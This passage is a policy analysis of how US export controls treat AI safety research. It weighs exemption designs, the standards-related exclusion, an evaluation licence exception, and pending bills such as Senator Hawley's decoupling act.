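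The lab could reply that interpretability researchers do study weights directly, and that nobody can fully check its findings without the weights. That argument is more convincing for a small model trained to deceive for research than for a leading commercial model. It also stops working once someone else can reproduce the result from the paper, because the lab then no longer needs to release the weights to support its findings.

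## Should safety research have its own exemption?

A broad exemption for AI safety research would probably be a mistake, but there is a good case for a narrow one that covers safety testing. The EAR currently have neither, and their exclusions for published information and fundamental research depend on how open the work is. They therefore treat a published paper on stopping models from deceiving people the same as a published paper on making them better at chess. If both papers were unpublished, they would also be treated the same as each other.

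A purpose-based rule for safety work would be new, but it would have precedents in a few narrower provisions that depend on purpose. These include the note on vulnerability disclosure, Licence Exception ACE, and section 734.10(b), which excludes some information from the EAR when people share it to develop or apply a technical standard.

An exemption for safety research would also change less than its supporters might hope. Most unpublished alignment methods are EAR99, and most recipients can receive them without a licence. The exemption would matter mainly when the recipient is on the Entity List, when an evaluation contains listed biological or cyber material, when the work involves advanced chip designs, or when BIS has restricted a model by letter or by a new rule.

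### The case for an exemption

An unsafe AI system built in one country can harm people in another, so a developer may benefit when its rivals use better safeguards. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides gained from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

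The Entity List can hinder similar help with AI. If a listed Chinese laboratory is training a powerful model, an American company may need a licence to send it an unpublished method for keeping that model under control. The company could publish the method instead but may have good reasons not to, for example if the details would also help people defeat the safeguard.

Foreign researchers do much of the safety testing. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a small group of outside evaluators, including Deloitte Consulting, Nemesys Insights and Britain's AI institute, that often relies on foreign specialists. One round of testing can require several authorisations from two agencies. If the test finds a problem, the people who repair the safeguards may need to see the same controlled material, which can require more licences. A company in a hurry could respond by using only American testers or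 by testing less.

The best evidence that uncertainty stops people from sharing comes from work on technical standards. In a rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS found that American companies had "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies", partly because listed organisations took part. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed organisation might attend. Another warned that listed companies, if shut out, might not disclose the security flaws they discovered.

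Those comments came from organisations that wanted looser rules, and they were about meetings, not publication. Nobody seems to have measured how many safety papers or collaborations export controls have prevented. But BIS accepted the complaint, and lawyers for a safety team would face similar uncertainty to lawyers for a standards group.

### The case against

Some safety research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators also look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model, so that they don't underestimate it. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Even a test that contains no such technique can help someone build a dangerous system by letting them measure their progress.

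Other safety work reveals weaknesses. For example, a study of how AI might attack a country's power grid could require detailed knowledge of the grid. In joint projects, a partner could also hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse the computers it was lent.

"Safety" is also an easy label to claim. The same engineers may use the same method to make a model refuse dangerous requests and to make it follow a paying customer's instructions. An official deciding which purpose came first would mostly have to rely on the company's word.

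Good motives also don't make dangerous information safer. A working protocol for producing a pathogen is just as useful to a thief when an evaluator wrote it for safety research.

Researchers can already share open work with anyone, so an exemption would mainly help people who want to give information to some foreigners while keeping it from the public. Sometimes that is the responsible choice, but the exemption would also help companies that only want to protect their trade secrets.

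Much of this disagreement is about who receives the work. Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation between rivals, such as the United States and China, and judge evaluations and shared infrastructure riskier than shared protocols or research on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system). Bloomfield and colleagues want to make it easier for American labs to test models with specialists from friendly countries. Both can be right, because giving a pathogen test to a British biologist carries a different risk from giving it to a Chinese military university. An exemption that depended only on the word "safety" would treat the two cases alike.

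Shared protocols rarely need a subject-based exemption because they mostly contain common knowledge. Research on verification can involve the design of advanced chips, where an exemption would make a real difference but the risk to the government is also greatest. This is another reason to prefer an exemption that limits both what material can be shared and who can receive it.

### Five possible designs

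The main options differ in how much they leave to the company's own judgement.

| Design | Who would qualify | Who would decide | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS guidance or an advisory opinion | Anyone whose work fits the description | The lab, at its own risk, unless BIS investigates | A company calls ordinary product testing a safety evaluation |
| An exclusion modelled on the standards rule | Anyone who shares low-level material for a safety purpose | The lab, without applying | Two companies swap training methods and publish a token safety report |
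| A licence exception for evaluations | Approved organisations and screened specialists from low-risk countries | BIS, with the State Department doing the same for arms data | An approved lab uses the material in its products, or officials approve only companies they like |
| A carve-out in a future control on models | Foreign staff, fellows and outside evaluators who do defined work | BIS, when it writes the rule | A developer signs up a foreign customer as an "evaluator" |
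| A statute | Whoever meets Congress's definition | Congress first, then BIS and perhaps the courts | Companies lobby for a definition that covers their normal business |

**Guidance** would be the quickest option. Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to explain which licences suit AI biosecurity tests, promise response times for applications, and confirm that genuine tests don't count as support for biological weapons. Confirming this would take the government almost no effort and would reassure American testers who now have to infer it.

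OpenAI's request for a general authorisation was broader, because Lehane's letter also covers safety work in "other sensitive domains". The work would involve "vetted personnel", but the letter does not specify who would vet them or which other domains would count as sensitive. If OpenAI decided both, the authorisation would have few limits. Neither agency appears to have granted the request.

BIS guidance can't authorise something the regulations forbid, and the agency can withdraw it. BIS rescinded its 2019 opinion on standards within a year. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two models despite BIS's published opinions on cloud computing. A lab could reasonably rely on guidance to plan next month's test, but not a five-year partnership.

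### The standards rule as a model

The rule on standards is the closest thing the EAR have to an exemption for useful cooperation with restricted organisations. BIS took five years to reach the present version. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, BIS issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep working with it on 5G standards. In June 2020, BIS replaced this with a rule that allowed the release of some low-level technology to Huawei in standards organisations.

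In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to other listed organisations, but only to those listed under one section of the EAR. More than 400 additions to the list since June 2020 had relied on other sections. Companies still had to check every participant. Six commenters told BIS that the controls were holding back American participation.

The July 2024 rule solved this by moving the provision to section 734.10(b). People often call it a licence exception, but it is an exclusion, so information that meets its conditions isn't subject to the EAR at all. It applies when someone releases technology or software for a "standards-related activity" and meets both of these conditions:

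- The material is EAR99, is on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons, or falls within certain entries for encryption.
- The activity is for a published standard, or the participants intend to publish the standard that results.

BIS concluded that the danger of losing American influence over standards "far outweighs" the risk of giving listed organisations this limited material.

Safety teams can already use the provision. Suppose a California lab and a Huawei engineer both belong to a group that is writing a public standard for testing whether AI agents hide their mistakes. The lab can explain its unpublished EAR99 test to her if the explanation is for developing the standard. The lab must intend for the group to publish the standard, but it doesn't have to publish its test. The definition also includes "implementing" and "applying" a standard, so the lab could probably help her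 use the finished standard on one of Huawei's models. The separate ban on supporting weapons programmes and military intelligence would still apply.

A safety version could keep the two conditions but replace "standard" with something like "safety method". The first condition would work well because it would exclude pathogen protocols, exploits and advanced chip designs while letting labs discuss ordinary alignment methods with listed universities.

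The second condition would be much harder to copy. Outsiders can read a standard and usually tell whether a technical exchange was related to it, but almost any improvement to a model could lead to a safety paper. If the rule required only that some finding become public, a company could give a listed laboratory its whole training recipe and publish only a two-page paper on how the model refuses requests. If the rule required the company to publish everything it shared, the exemption would add little to the fundamental research exclusion. BIS might find wording between the two, such as exempting only the details a reader would need to check the published result.

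An exclusion has a large advantage over a licence exception because it could protect safety work from a letter under section 744.22, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. That section applies to items subject to the EAR, and the only licence exception it allows is a narrow part of GOV. If BIS sent a similar letter now, a new licence exception for safety work wouldn't help unless BIS also amended the section. Under an exclusion, a company could argue that the letter had no effect on foreign engineers who used an EAR99 model to repair its safeguards. BIS would be reluctant to grant an exclusion for the same reason.

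### A licence exception for evaluations

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a licence exception in the EAR and a matching exemption in the arms rules. Approved organisations could test models for biological risks with foreign specialists without applying each time. They suggest several possible conditions:

- The specialists come from specified low-risk countries.
- The organisation has biosecurity rules and screens its staff.
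- It keeps records of its evaluations for the government to review.
- Auditors check periodically that it is meeting the conditions.

The proposal would extend the same approach to chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, since labs usually run these together. This is the most convincing of the five designs because it deals with a problem labs actually have, it covers material that is often on the control list, and its records and audits would make false claims easier to catch.

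An exemption limited to approved organisations and listed countries would still have gaps. Independent researchers might never qualify as approved organisations, and a small nonprofit would find the paperwork harder than OpenAI would. An Indian virologist who had worked in the same laboratory as her British colleague for ten years would still need a licence if India weren't on the list. BIS could reduce this problem by letting approved organisations nominate individuals from unlisted countries for advance clearance.

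The exemption should also be limited to testing and repair. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that export controls give developers a reason to test carefully, because a developer may be responsible if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users. Exempting any company with a safety programme would weaken this incentive, while an exemption only for giving that information to a vetted tester would preserve it.

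### A carve-out or a statute

BIS could still introduce a new control on models. As *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out, the end of the AI Diffusion Rule left the authority under ECRA and the EAR intact. A new control could include an exemption for safety research from the start.

The Diffusion Rule's exemption for permanent employees left out many visiting safety fellows. A better exemption would be based on the work, such as repairing safeguards or testing a model for dangerous abilities, and cover employees, fellows and outside evaluators who do it. To stop customers from posing as evaluators, BIS could forbid evaluators from using the model commercially or training on its answers, and require the developer to keep logs.

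The Commerce Department tried a kind of exemption on 26 June, when it let American organisations on its own list use Mythos 5 again. Chatham House reports that the G7 countries also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced AI, and warns that admitting only certain countries would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between those with access and those without. Published criteria would be fairer than a private list and would let a foreign safety institute find out why officials had turned it down.

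A statute is the only option that the Commerce Department couldn't undo by itself. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. He notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for something similar days before the June letter. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Neither was writing about an exemption for safety research, but a law of this kind could include one. It could also set a deadline for decisions and let companies challenge them in court, since without that right they might have no practical way to enforce the exemption.

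Asking Congress to act is risky, because it may decide to restrict more. A May 2024 bill would have given the Commerce Department express authority over AI systems and removed obstacles in sanctions law to controlling open-source models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US lawmakers unveil bill for easier AI model export controls* (2024). It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A similar bill today could leave safety researchers who rely on downloadable models worse off.

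For now, the best combination would be guidance on the weapons question, then the licence exception for evaluations. A carve-out can wait until BIS proposes a control that needs one, though labs could ask for one in their comments on the November 2026 rule.

### Senator Hawley's bill

Several proposals would make research collaboration harder. The most sweeping is a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced on 29 January 2025, after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek. According to his office, in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, the bill would ban trade in AI technology with China, American companies' AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and investment in Chinese AI.

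The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would prohibit Americans from intentionally doing AI research in China or in collaboration with any Chinese university, laboratory or company. The bill counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. The ban would apply to individuals and universities as well as companies, so an American professor who wrote an alignment paper with a colleague at a Hong Kong university would break the law.

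A separate clause forbids the intentional transfer of "information relating to research" on AI directly to or from China or one of these organisations. It has no exception for published work, fundamental research or safety research. Posting a preprint publicly might be lawful, because the bill covers only direct transfers, but emailing it to a professor in Beijing would not be. The clause would surely face a First Amendment challenge.

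The definition of AI includes any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which is broad enough to cover a spreadsheet if read literally.

An organisation that broke the research ban could be fined up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million. Both would lose their federal grants, contracts and licences, and become ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also sue for three times its losses. Permanent residents could face deportation, because the bill would add the offence to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies.

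As of July 2026, LegiScan listed no amendments to the bill and no action on it since the day Hawley introduced it, when the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argue that the bill would damage America's technical lead. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, but that most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors. The bill's ban would therefore end this partnership but wouldn't change who writes most American safety papers.

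### Pressure on fundamental research

Other proposals would keep the wording of the fundamental research exclusion but restrict the funding for the research or the people involved in it. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes the main ones as of March 2026.

The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would bar federal funding for fundamental research in collaboration with certain foreign organisations, including Chinese universities that support national defence. A university could still do the work with private money, and its results could still fall outside the EAR. The bill was pending in March 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

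A draft amendment to the defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year would have required universities to track staff who did Pentagon-funded research relating to items under dual-use controls. If those researchers left and went to work with certain foreign organisations, both they and the university would have had to tell the Commerce Department. Congress left the amendment out of the final law.

The White House science office took a softer approach in November 2025 and asked the public how to protect sensitive research without overburdening researchers. The request did not change any rules.

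Pressure for more restrictions comes partly from particular cases. In February 2026 two committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor. About 58 of the professor's joint papers acknowledged support from the Energy Department, and 31 of them were with a Chinese research centre on the Entity List. Joint papers like these can be lawful under the EAR if the work is open. Critics of the exclusion therefore think it is too generous, while its defenders think the critics are trying to restrict ordinary science.

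New funding conditions could affect the exclusion indirectly. Mayer Brown expects more grants to require security plans and disclosures about staff. Disclosure alone shouldn't change the status of the research, but giving an agency the right to decide which foreigners may take part could, because that is a national security control. An alignment group that takes such a grant should read its terms before assuming that the exclusion still applies.

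### Restrictions proposed for the sake of safety

Some people who worry about AI want governments to restrict more research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban research into more efficient AI chips and some work on making AI more capable, even if that work used no extra computing power. The proposal cites the deemed-export rule and the State Department's arms rules as precedents for controlling knowledge, and suggests that countries could start by controlling the publication and funding of research.

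The treaty is only a proposal, but it shows a problem with drafting an exemption. A training method that makes a model both more obedient and more capable might qualify as safety research under a broad American exemption, while the treaty's supporters could see it as the kind of work that should be stopped.
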